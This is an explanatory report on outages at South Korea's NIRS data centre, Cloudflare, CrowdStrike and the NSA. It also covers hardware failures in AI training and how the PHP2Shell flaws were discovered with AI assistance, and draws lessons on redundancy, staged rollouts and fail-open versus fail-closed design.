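Data centres use batteries to keep servers running after a power cut until the generators start. When the Daejeon centre opened in 2005, its batteries had their own room in the basement, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee. After 2012 NIRS put batteries in the computer rooms, and in 2014 it bought its first lithium-ion batteries. A fire at a private data centre in 2022 alerted it to the danger, and in 2024 it began a project to separate batteries and servers again. The work that started the Daejeon fire was part of this project.

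South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings in September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reported that NIRS had hired two companies for 3.04 billion won, or about $2 million. The companies illegally subcontracted the work, which ended up with two firms not registered for electrical work. NIRS knew that outside workers were coming but did not check who employed them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *5 charged over data center fire with discovery of illegal subcontracting* (2025) reported that these workers had often installed battery systems but had almost never moved one.

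The workers switched off the main power at 7:09 pm. Witnesses told police that the batteries' own connection to the power supply stayed on (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Police investigation reveals auxiliary power remained on during NIRS data center fire*, 2025). The battery that caught fire first was about 80% charged, while manufacturers recommend less than 30% before a move. The auditor also found that the workers had not properly insulated the cable ends. It presumed that sparks between two battery racks started the fire, at about 8:15 pm.

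An overheated lithium-ion cell gives off heat and flammable gas, which can ignite the cells next to it. The fire burned 384 battery units and gutted the room. Before firefighters arrived, NIRS staff did not cut the room's power or bring out waterproof sheets, though their manual required both. They then asked the firefighters to avoid using water, which cools burning batteries but ruins servers. The room had power until 11:02 pm, and firefighters did not put the fire out until 6 pm the next day.

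The National Fire Agency had decided to inspect the centre before the fire, but a NIRS official refused to let inspectors into the server rooms because they were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The newspaper dates the agency's decision to five months before the fire, while Segye Ilbo (세계일보)'s *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* dates it to April 2024. On either date, an inspection would probably have taken place before the battery work began, so it could not have caught the unsafe dismantling, but it might have found weaknesses in the centre's plans for a fire. NIRS could easily have let the inspectors in with an escort, so the refusal looks like excessive security even though it probably did not cause the fire.

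### Ninety-five days of recovery

The fire directly damaged only 96 systems, but staff shut down all the others in the early hours of 27 September. After the fire was out, engineers had to repair the cooling on the lower floors and then restart the network and security equipment before they could begin restoring services at 8 pm on 28 September. On the fifth floor, they also had to clean dust out of surviving machines. The government spent almost two weeks restoring its systems without knowing how many had stopped. It first counted 647 and corrected the number to 709 on 9 October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

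Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that officials expected to restore the 96 damaged systems within a month. By 14 November engineers had restored 693 of the 709 systems in Daejeon. They moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu and finished on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. A system restored that day was available for about 74% of the year.

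The outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and the booking of cremations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Automated reporting of infectious diseases stopped too. Civil servants lost their email and used private messaging apps until it returned, so the outage also put confidentiality at risk.

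Segye Ilbo reported that only 54 of the 709 systems (7.6%) had a disaster recovery system, a prepared way to restore the service after losing the main equipment. One agency had asked for one in March 2024, but NIRS told it to wait for a policy decision. NIRS had also set no target times for restoring the most important services. After the fire, it concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms, and 12 of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to return.

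NIRS put the damage at 59.7 billion won. A study for the auditor that included the cost to society put it at 351.1 billion won, or about $250 million. By October 2025 police had booked five people, including one NIRS official, for negligence resulting in a fire.

### Why the shared drive had no other copy

About 125,000 people actually used the government's shared drive, G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of files. An official at the Ministry of the Interior and Safety called it "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and said that, unlike other systems, it had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. A colleague said that documents submitted for approval were also stored in a separate system, so the government believed it still had its final reports. The files lost for good were therefore probably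 mostly drafts, notes and other working papers.

The drive's size is a poor reason for not backing it up. At the $20 per terabyte a month assumed earlier for Opexus's backups, storing a second copy would cost about $206,000 a year, or $1.65 per user. Secure government storage could cost ten times as much and still be cheap compared with the loss. Making the first copy at one gigabyte per second would take about ten days, and later backups would only need to copy changes.

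PC Gamer's *Data center fire in South Korea* relayed a report that the ministry had told staff to store everything on G-Drive and not on their office computers. The official evidence does not support blaming a security rule for the loss of the files, although keeping documents off office computers does limit what a thief can take from one. Nam (2019), in *4차 산업혁명 시대의 기록관리 현실과 전망*, cites the ministry's 2018 rule on the drive and explains that the government introduced it so that staff could share files and work anywhere. Nam, a records specialist at another ministry, does not mention security as a reason. The National AI Strategy Committee's report on the fire does not discuss the drive.

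Security may still have been one of the motives for the instruction, but the case is not good evidence that excessive security caused the loss. Staff who followed it no longer had the spare copies that usually accumulate on people's own computers. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its work on the drive and suffered some of the worst losses. An employer can reasonably ban local copies, but it then has to back up the files itself.

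### How often hardware fails in AI systems

A fire on this scale is rare, but large AI systems have smaller hardware failures all the time because they use so many parts. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training a language model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults and the rest to other causes, such as software bugs.

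Each processor was fairly reliable, with one interruption for every 5.8 years of running. But all the processors work on the same training step and have to wait for one another, so a single failure can stop the whole run. At the same rate per processor, a run using 100,000 of them would be interrupted about every half hour.

Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models suggests that this estimate is realistic. Google trained the models on its own chips in more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted the work several times an hour. Its software drops the group of chips that contains the fault and continues with the others at about 97% of normal speed. The switch takes tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines took ten minutes or more.

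Fast recovery matters a great deal when failures are this frequent. If a run stops after every 30 minutes of work and needs ten minutes to restart, the usual formula gives an availability of 75%. Cutting the restart to 30 seconds raises availability to about 98%. The run also has to repeat any work done since its last checkpoint, so engineers save checkpoints more often on larger systems, which takes time and storage.

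A government department that only uses a finished model is much less exposed to equipment failure. A large service normally runs many copies of the model on separate groups of servers. If one group in ten fails, the service loses a tenth of its capacity and users may not notice. But a department that runs a single copy on one server loses its whole service when that server fails, even if failures are rare.

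### Faulty chips that keep running

Some faulty chips give wrong answers without stopping or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an example at Meta. One part of a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, but handled many other calculations correctly. A program that unpacked compressed files used such calculations to work out the size of each file. When it got zero, it treated the file as empty and skipped it, so users found files missing.

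Memory chips often store extra bits that reveal when a value has changed, but most arithmetic has no such check. A fault can also come and go with temperature or the numbers being processed, so a chip may pass its factory tests and fail months later.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how silent data corruption affects language models. They trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of this problem, and compared the results with the same training on healthy machines. Most of the errors were small, but some models ended up with different weights, and in some cases the training error suddenly jumped. A developer could finish a run on a faulty machine without noticing that the faults had changed the model.

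Operators look for these chips mainly by running calculations with known answers, or by repeating some of the real work and comparing the results. They can run the known calculations while a machine is out of service or in short bursts between jobs. Frequent tests find faults sooner but leave less time for real work. Repeating all the real work would double the computing required, so Google repeats only the training steps with suspicious measurements. If the results differ, it compares figures from each chip to find the faulty one.

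While training Gemini 2.5, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because their measurements looked suspicious, and 6% of these repeats revealed a real hardware error. That is about one confirmed error in every 6,700 steps, for very little extra computing. However, this method can miss errors that don't make the measurements look suspicious. A department that uses AI to decide benefit claims could send a fixed set of test claims through each server every night and compare the answers. It would first need to turn off the model's randomness, because otherwise healthy servers could also give different answers.

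### Telling a fault from an attack

Repeating a training run on other machines to test for tampering does not always distinguish a faulty chip from an attack. The problem will disappear on other hardware whether the original machine has a faulty chip or an intruder has altered its built-in software. An intermittent chip fault may not recur even on the same machine, so a clean second run there does not rule out a fault.

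Staff in Daejeon could see the fire, but to people trying to use a government website, the outage looked the same as a denial-of-service attack. The auditor took almost a year to publish its account of the cause, and even then it only presumed where the sparks had started. In October 2025, within weeks of the fire, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety acknowledged that hackers had got into the government's network, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026). The committee does not connect the two events. However, an accidental fire can coincide with an intrusion, and it can destroy the logs that would reveal one.

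Recovery also creates opportunities for intruders. NIRS brought in outside experts, and the government planned to use as many specialist server-cleaning companies as it could find. These outsiders needed to enter rooms that had been closed to fire inspectors. Vetting each one thoroughly would have delayed restoring public services, so an operator should decide before an emergency whom to admit and who will escort them.

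Engineers who want to restore a service quickly will replace a suspect machine, wipe it and put it back to work. This is usually the right response to a hardware fault, but it destroys the evidence if someone tampered with the machine. A cheap compromise is to set the suspect server aside for a week, which costs about $2,700 in lost computing time if it has eight GPUs worth $2 an hour each. This is sensible after an unexplained fault, but doing it after every routine failure would waste money in a system that has several an hour.

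### How much to duplicate, and who guards the copies

The simplest kind of redundancy is a spare that takes over when a part fails. Two servers in the same room protect against a broken disk, but the Daejeon fire would have destroyed both. Surviving a fire requires a second site. The National AI Strategy Committee proposed four levels of protection, based on how much harm an outage would do.

| Type of system | Example | Target time for recovery | Method |
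|---|---|---|---|
| National core | Resident registration | Up to 1 hour | Two centres run the service at the same time |
| Essential public service | Disease control information | 3 to 12 hours | A standby system at another site takes over |
| Important administration | Budget and accounting | 1 to 5 days | Staff restart the service on other servers from copied data |
| General | Agency websites | No target | A backup copy at another site |

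Costs rise steeply towards the top of the table. In 2026 the government planned to spend 212 billion won on running 13 systems in two places at once, or about 16.3 billion per system, and 94 billion on copying the data of another 121, or about 0.8 billion per system. Running all 709 systems in two places at the same price per system would cost about 11.6 trillion won, 33 times the estimated damage from the fire. The true total could be much lower, because the 13 systems may be unusually large. Even so, protecting an agency's public website in this way would be over-securing.

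The cheaper plan for 134 systems is easier to justify. It costs 306 billion won, slightly less than the damage from one fire like Daejeon's. If such a fire happened once every ten years and the plan prevented all the damage, it would pay for itself in about nine years, excluding running costs. The plan would actually prevent only part of the damage, but it would also help after floods, power cuts and some cyberattacks.

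A standby system may not work when it is needed, so operators have to test it. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, does this by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning. The committee's plan requires agencies with recovery systems to run at least one realistic exercise a year. Managers dislike these exercises because they interrupt real services, but a short, planned interruption is usually better than discovering a fault during a fire.

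Redundancy protects much less against an attacker. If two sites copy every change immediately, a deletion by a saboteur or an error from a faulty chip reaches both within seconds. Recovery requires older copies that an insider can't reach, like the protected backups described for Opexus.

Each extra copy also gives a thief another place to steal from. Suppose two sites each have a 1% chance of burning down and a 1% chance of a theft every year, all independent of one another. The chance of losing both copies to fire in the same year is 0.01%, but the chance that someone steals at least one copy is almost 2%. Encryption makes a stolen backup useless without the key, but the operator then has to keep the key somewhere the same fire cannot reach.

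For this reason, South Korea's plan would keep classified data in government or other public data centres and move less sensitive data to private cloud companies. A copy in the cloud would survive a fire in a government building, but the government would have to trust the company's staff as well as its own.

An agency can treat its AI systems the same way. If it uses a model that anyone can download, it can keep extra copies of the weights wherever is convenient, because they give a thief nothing new. If it has trained the model on confidential records, it should keep one protected copy at a second site and avoid spreading others across many servers, because someone who steals the weights may be able to extract parts of those records. The agency also needs remote copies of the training data and the record of how staff configured the system, because it cannot download those again.

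## A security filter that stopped the network: Cloudflare in November 2025

Running copies of a service at several sites protects it against a fire like the one in Daejeon, but not against a faulty file that reaches every site at once. On 18 November 2025 such a file spread through the network of Cloudflare, a San Francisco company with data centres in hundreds of cities. For about three hours, visitors to many of its customers' websites saw error pages. The file belonged to a machine-learning model that Cloudflare uses to tell people from bots (automated visitors), so the failure involved an AI system but no attack.

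Cloudflare handles traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, according to Chapman's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupting transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025). A visitor's browser connects to the nearest Cloudflare server instead of the website's own. The Cloudflare server delivers the page and filters out hostile traffic.

### From a permissions change to a crash

In its report on the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains that the bot filter gives every request a score, which customers can use to decide whom to block. The filter's model bases the score on features, which are individual traits of a request. A program rebuilt a file of these features from a database every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the filter could keep up with new kinds of bots.

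At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database. Some queries ran through a shared system account, and the company wanted each to run under the account of the user who made it. Cloudflare could then set limits for each user and stop one bad query from affecting everyone else. As a step towards this, the change let users see descriptions of some underlying tables they could already read.

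The program that built the feature file queried a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, the query also returned the columns of the underlying table, so features appeared more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software on Cloudflare's servers had reserved memory for 200. The new file contained more than 200. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled, and the company does not explain the difference.

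The software checked the limit correctly but had no code to handle a file that exceeded it, so it crashed. Because the bot filter ran inside the program that handles customers' traffic, the crash stopped the traffic too. Cloudflare was replacing that program at the time. Sites still on the older version stayed up, but every visitor got a score of zero, which marked them as a bot. Sites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away people as well, while sites that ignored it worked normally.

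### Three hours to find the file

Cloudflare's timeline puts the first errors at 11:28, although the same report gives 11:20 elsewhere. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, puts them at about 11:30. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later.

Cloudflare's engineers were slow to find the cause because the network kept recovering. The permissions change was reaching the database's machines gradually, and the file was faulty only if the program built it on a machine that already had the change, so every five minutes the network could get a good file or a bad one. Engineers do not expect an internal error to come and go like this, and they suspected a denial-of-service attack. The company told Reuters of a spike in "unusual traffic", according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare down* (2025). Cloudflare's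 public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also stopped loading. This was a coincidence, but it convinced some staff that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

At 13:05 engineers routed two internal services around the newest software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped the program from producing new copies at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent an earlier, working file to the whole network. Most traffic then returned to normal, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

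The main outage lasted about three hours. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) gives five and a half hours, which includes the later repairs. In December Cloudflare gave two hours and ten minutes, perhaps excluding the periods when the network had recovered. Three hours of downtime still leaves availability at 99.97% for the year.

Security measures lengthened the repair. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that access controls kept staff from tools they needed. Customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel could not change their settings to bypass Cloudflare, because the login check that confirms users are human had also failed.

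### AI services and public bodies that lost access

OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video generator Sora were among the services affected, and users reported problems with Anthropic's Claude. New Jersey Transit warned that its website might be slow or unavailable, and New York City's emergency management office received reports of trouble with city services. The French railway company SNCF warned that some timetables might be out of date, according to MPR News' *Cloudflare resolves outage that impacted thousands, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025). These reports describe problems with websites and online information, and none mentions a stopped train or a malfunctioning AI model.

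An agency that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost both that morning, because both relied on Cloudflare.

### Failing open and failing closed

A protective component fails open if it lets everything through when it breaks, and fails closed if it lets nothing through. On the newer software, Cloudflare's bot filter failed closed. Failing open would have been better for most websites, because visitors can still use a timetable page, for example, if it is open to bots for three hours.

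But failing open is also risky. During the outage, some customers were able to route their visitors around Cloudflare, and lost all its other protections as well. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several well-known sites appeared to have done this for about eight hours, longer than the outage. One company he worked with saw a huge increase in logged activity and did not yet know how much of it was hostile. A filter that always fails open also gives attackers a reason to crash it, so a login page under a password-guessing attack should probably fail closed.

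The choice depends on what each kind of failure would cost. Suppose an agency would lose $60,000 if its website were down for three hours, and running without the filter for that time carries a 1% chance of an intrusion. Failing open is then cheaper as long as an intrusion would cost less than $6 million.

A plant's safety system should normally fail closed. For example, a boiler's safety system cuts off the fuel when the pressure gets too high. It should also cut off the fuel if the pressure sensor breaks, because an unnecessary shutdown loses some production, while an explosion could kill people. The cooling water valve should stay open instead. To avoid needless shutdowns, engineers can fit three sensors and stop the boiler only when two of them show a dangerous pressure.

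Cloudflare now prefers a third option, which it calls "fail stale". The software rejects a file it can't read and keeps using the last good one. This suits a bot filter, because an hour-old list of features is nearly as good as a new one, but it would be dangerous for a boiler, whose controls need the current pressure.

An agency has to make the same decision about a filter that protects an AI assistant from prompt injection. If the filter crashes, the agency could stop the assistant from reading outside email but let staff keep using it to search internal files.

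### The outage of 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage while protecting customers from a flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. The flaw, which developers had disclosed that week, let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The React team rated its severity at 10, the maximum, according to TechInformed.

Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory to check it for attacks. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it began raising this amount from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte to protect more React users, and released the change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off. They made this second change through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

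They turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and it triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Claude was affected again. Engineers declared an incident after three minutes but needed another 21 to reverse the change. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because engineers need ways to adjust a running system when it does something unexpected.

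No AI model was involved in the December outage, which suggests that machine learning was not essential to the November one either. In both cases, programmers had assumed that the software would always receive valid data. The November error crashed the newer version of the traffic-handling program, while the December error existed only in the older version. Cloudflare was running both only because it was still replacing the older version, but the overlap kept each fault from reaching every customer.

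### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The US security company CrowdStrike had caused a more damaging failure of the same kind on 19 July 2024. It sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which detects intruders. The update disabled about 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024). The affected users included airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget.

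CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a detection feature, introduced in February 2024, that defined 21 inputs when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The company's tests and the first four updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. The tool that checked updates before release had missed the mismatch because it was also set up for 21 inputs.

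Falcon includes AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty update contained a separate set of detection rules. If the software had failed open, the computers would have kept running with one detection feature missing.

Recovery from the CrowdStrike outage was much harder than at Cloudflare, where engineers could repair the network by sending out one good file. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes (VentureBeat, *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*), but this did little for computers that had already crashed. The fix was to start each one in safe mode, a limited version of Windows, and delete the faulty file (GeekWire, *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*). Ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

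### Releasing security updates in stages

Both companies already released new software versions in stages, starting with their own staff and watching for faults before expanding to more and more customers. They did not do this with the small, frequent files that adjust the software's behaviour. CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, but that setting did not hold back the July file.

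The companies treated these files differently because attackers change their methods quickly, and a late update leaves customers exposed. But a staged release can be quick. A company could send an update to 1% of computers, then to 10%, then to the rest, waiting 20 minutes after each of the first two steps, and most customers would get it only 40 minutes late. If CrowdStrike had done this in July 2024 and stopped after the first step, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

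The delay does more harm during an attack. If criminals are breaking into 300 unprotected computers an hour, waiting 40 minutes allows up to 200 more intrusions. But if one update in 1,000 would crash 8.5 million computers, sending updates to everyone at once causes an average of 8,500 crashes per update. A company might still accept that risk if the intruders were reaching hospital records, but few updates are so urgent. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network within seconds. Customers face a similar choice over when to install a patch, as an outage on a classified US network showed.

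A company also has to choose the right change to roll out gradually. In November, Cloudflare introduced the database permissions gradually, as good practice recommends, but sent the resulting file everywhere at once. The gradual start did not limit the damage, and it made the fault harder to find because the network kept recovering.

### What the companies promised and what they have done

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists the fixes ready on 6 August 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported more a year after the outage. Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had finished the work that would have prevented both of its outages.

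| Company | Promised change | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Check the number of inputs and test every update | Mostly done by 6 August 2024, with further checks due that month |
| CrowdStrike | Release detection rules in stages | Done by 6 August 2024 |
| CrowdStrike | Let customers decide when to receive new rules | Begun by August 2024, and customers could keep a chosen version by July 2025 |
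| Cloudflare | Release configuration changes in stages | Done "in most cases" by spring 2026 |
| Cloudflare | Keep the last good file, or decide in advance how each component fails | Done for products critical to customers' traffic by spring 2026 |
| Cloudflare | Give engineers emergency access to repair tools | Backup access for 18 key services, and a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026 |

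Cloudflare had set itself a deadline of the end of March 2026 and apparently finished in April. It was already working on staged releases when the December outage happened, and believes they would have helped prevent it. CrowdStrike also developed a feature that detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the computer into safe mode. A CrowdStrike executive described the company's staged releases to a US House subcommittee, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes*.

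Microsoft is trying to reduce the damage that security products can do to Windows computers. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a limited trial, due that July, of features that let security products run outside the kernel, so that a fault is less likely to crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike had cautioned in 2024 that much work remained before a strong security product could do without the kernel entirely. Microsoft also lists a tool for remotely repairing computers that cannot start, so that technicians would not have to visit each one.

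Almost all the evidence that CrowdStrike and Cloudflare made these changes comes from the companies themselves. A public agency that uses Falcon can at least test one of the changes directly, by sending new detection rules to a few spare computers first and delaying them on its most critical machines.

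## A security patch that took down a classified network: the NSA in November 2026

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike each sent computers around the world a faulty file that customers had no chance to test first. An organisation that installs its own patches can choose when to do so, but it must weigh the risk that a quick patch breaks something against the risk that an attacker uses the flaw first. NSANet, an internal network that carries classified information at the US National Security Agency (NSA), failed on 17 November 2026, and the country's intelligence director blamed a patch. The NSA gathers foreign communications and helps to protect the government's own. No published account describes NSANet as an AI system, but the case is relevant here because researchers had used AI to find the flaws that the patch apparently fixed.

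### How researchers found the flaws in PHP

PHP is a programming language that about 70% of websites use to build pages when a visitor requests them. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Both flaws concern the memory PHP sets aside for each request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) explains that in one, PHP runs out of memory partway through a request and may later treat the incomplete data as valid. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already released, so a later request can read or corrupt whatever is there. Both have a severity of 9.2 out of 10. A website can be vulnerable even if its own code is flawless, because the errors are in PHP itself.

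The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. On 30 July 2026, the Californian security firm Calif began examining PHP at the foundation's request, using tools from OpenAI. A Calif researcher identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August, as did OpenAI's own researchers. The security company Wiz found both flaws independently, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, although Tom's Hardware credits it with only one.

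It is unclear how much credit AI deserves. OpenAI, which sells GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved, presented the discovery as an example of what AI can do for defenders. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, summarising a WIRED report, attributes Calif's attack code partly to AI models and partly to human experts. Ryan Austin of Calif cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". People had already located the weak spot, so the case is better evidence that AI can turn a known and apparently harmless bug into a usable attack than that it can find bugs unaided.

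Tom's Hardware points out that the flaws might never have been exploitable without AI. That would justify leaving them unpatched only if attackers had no comparable models.

The fix took two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. The developers had planned to release it on 22 October, but released it a day early after details leaked on the 20th.

### The advice to patch at once or disconnect

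On the day of the release, CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, and the NSA told organisations to install the fixes immediately and to take offline any affected system they could not update. The NSA said the danger warranted immediate patching across the US government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*.

According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, CISA's advisory recommended listing every system that runs PHP, including products that contain it as a hidden component, and then patching the systems reachable from the internet first. A web application firewall might give some protection in the meantime. On 26 October CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to comply. That deadline did not apply to the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department.

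The evidence of attacks was alarming but hard to interpret. Cloudflare's chief executive reported thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and then millions. These attempts did not necessarily succeed, and *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reported that CISA uses "active exploitation" for both attempts and successful intrusions. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. Experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by 25 October, but the mass attacks many had feared had apparently not happened by 27 October, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

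Rapid patching may be the reason so few attacks succeeded, so this does not show that the advice was excessive. The instruction to disconnect was more disruptive. In Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution during updates, The Vanguard USA reported. Users lost access to those services to guard against an attack that might not have come.

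### The failure on 17 November

On the morning of Tuesday 17 November, a recorded message for NSA employees declared a "code yellow" at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. Emergency staff were to come in as usual and others at staggered times. By evening the message had returned to "code green", the normal state. Later that night it changed to "code orange", which closed the campus to most employees, according to BolNews' *NSA Classified Network Down, Campus Restricted*, relaying CNN. The agency did not explain the reversal. Managers may have thought the repair had worked and then found it hadn't.

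According to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), non-essential staff also received a "Code Gray" notice late on Tuesday to arrive at 10 am the next day. The agency then postponed their arrival to the afternoon. The cafeteria and a Starbucks on the campus stayed closed.

The NSA said that its most important work continued. A former senior official told CNN that a total failure was unlikely because NSANet is "more of a network of networks", and that analysis and reporting might suffer, but not top-priority work. Officials also had several other networks for reaching President Trump, who was travelling in Asia. These assurances come from the agency and people close to it, and outsiders cannot check them. Nobody has published how many employees lost a day's work or how many reports were late. If an agency ran an AI model on a network like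 this one, staff who could not log in would lose access to the model too, even if it was still working.

Reports differ on when the network recovered. On 18 November two people familiar with it told CBS News that it was running again (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). A source told Matishak the same day that the network was working but full restoration might take another day or two. On 20 November DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, cited people who said the outage appeared to be over. One day without the network would lower its availability for the year to 99.7%, and three days to 99.2%. The true figure is probably higher, because parts of the network seem to have kept working.

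The reports may differ partly because a network can be running before it can support all its users. Logging in put the heaviest load on NSANet, according to Matishak's source, so the agency staggered arrivals even after the network was back, much as a website limits incoming requests to avoid being overloaded. Suppose 12,000 employees need to log in and the system can handle 100 logins a minute. If they all arrive within half an hour, the system receives 400 requests a minute and may fail again. If they arrive evenly over two hours, it can just keep up.

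### "Routine maintenance" or an urgent patch

The NSA said on 17 November that it had experienced "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", but did not mention a patch. On the same day Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, told Fox Business that some systems, including some at the NSA, had not restarted as expected after organisations patched PHP. Matishak's source said Clayton's account was correct.

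The two explanations are compatible, because the NSA could have installed the patch during planned maintenance. But "routine" is an odd way to describe fixing flaws that the agency had told others to fix immediately.

Clayton also dated the PHP update to "about 10 days ago", although the fixes had come out 27 days before the failure. He may have misremembered or meant a later stage of the work. Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability. The link to PHP2Shell, which rests on Clayton and unnamed sources, is therefore likely but not certain.

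A secret network might use PHP, a language for websites, because internal websites need the same software as public ones and many other products include PHP. Staff usually have to restart a program to patch it, and the restart can reveal faults that did not matter while it was running. An organisation with an old version of PHP may have to move to a newer one, which can break programs written for the old one. An intelligence official told CBS News that the number and speed of changes can overwhelm ageing equipment. The NSA has not said whether any of these problems occurred at Fort Meade.

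### The other outages of that week

Several other large organisations had outages between 12 and 17 November. From the 12th to the 14th, many people could not use Microsoft's Outlook, Teams or Copilot. In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, according to an opinion article in Observer (2026). The defect was in servers that route network traffic, and one timeline dates it to a change made in July, before Calif began examining PHP (The Indian Express, *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*). Government agencies in the United States, Australia and Japan were among the users affected (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*). Agencies that relied on Copilot could therefore have lost access to an AI assistant, but nothing suggests that its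 model was at fault.

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted takeoffs nationwide for several hours. The Transportation Department traced the problem to a router installed while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre. The router flooded the air traffic control network with data. This was also a maintenance failure, but it did not involve a security patch.

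JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple also had problems that week, according to the Associated Press's *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). Apple's problems followed an internal update.

Many officials and security experts nevertheless saw a link between the surge in patches and the recent outages. Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI was revealing flaws so quickly that organisations had to patch many systems at once, including some too old to handle it. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official who now works for a technology investor, suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's outage. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that patching sometimes caused short-term disruption, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts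 say* (2026).

Rubio and Clayton also insisted that the outages were separate. Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that they had followed maintenance and technical changes and were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, found the timing "too coincidental". He wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. He offered no evidence of an attack, but his request was reasonable because a separate team might notice something the original investigators had missed.

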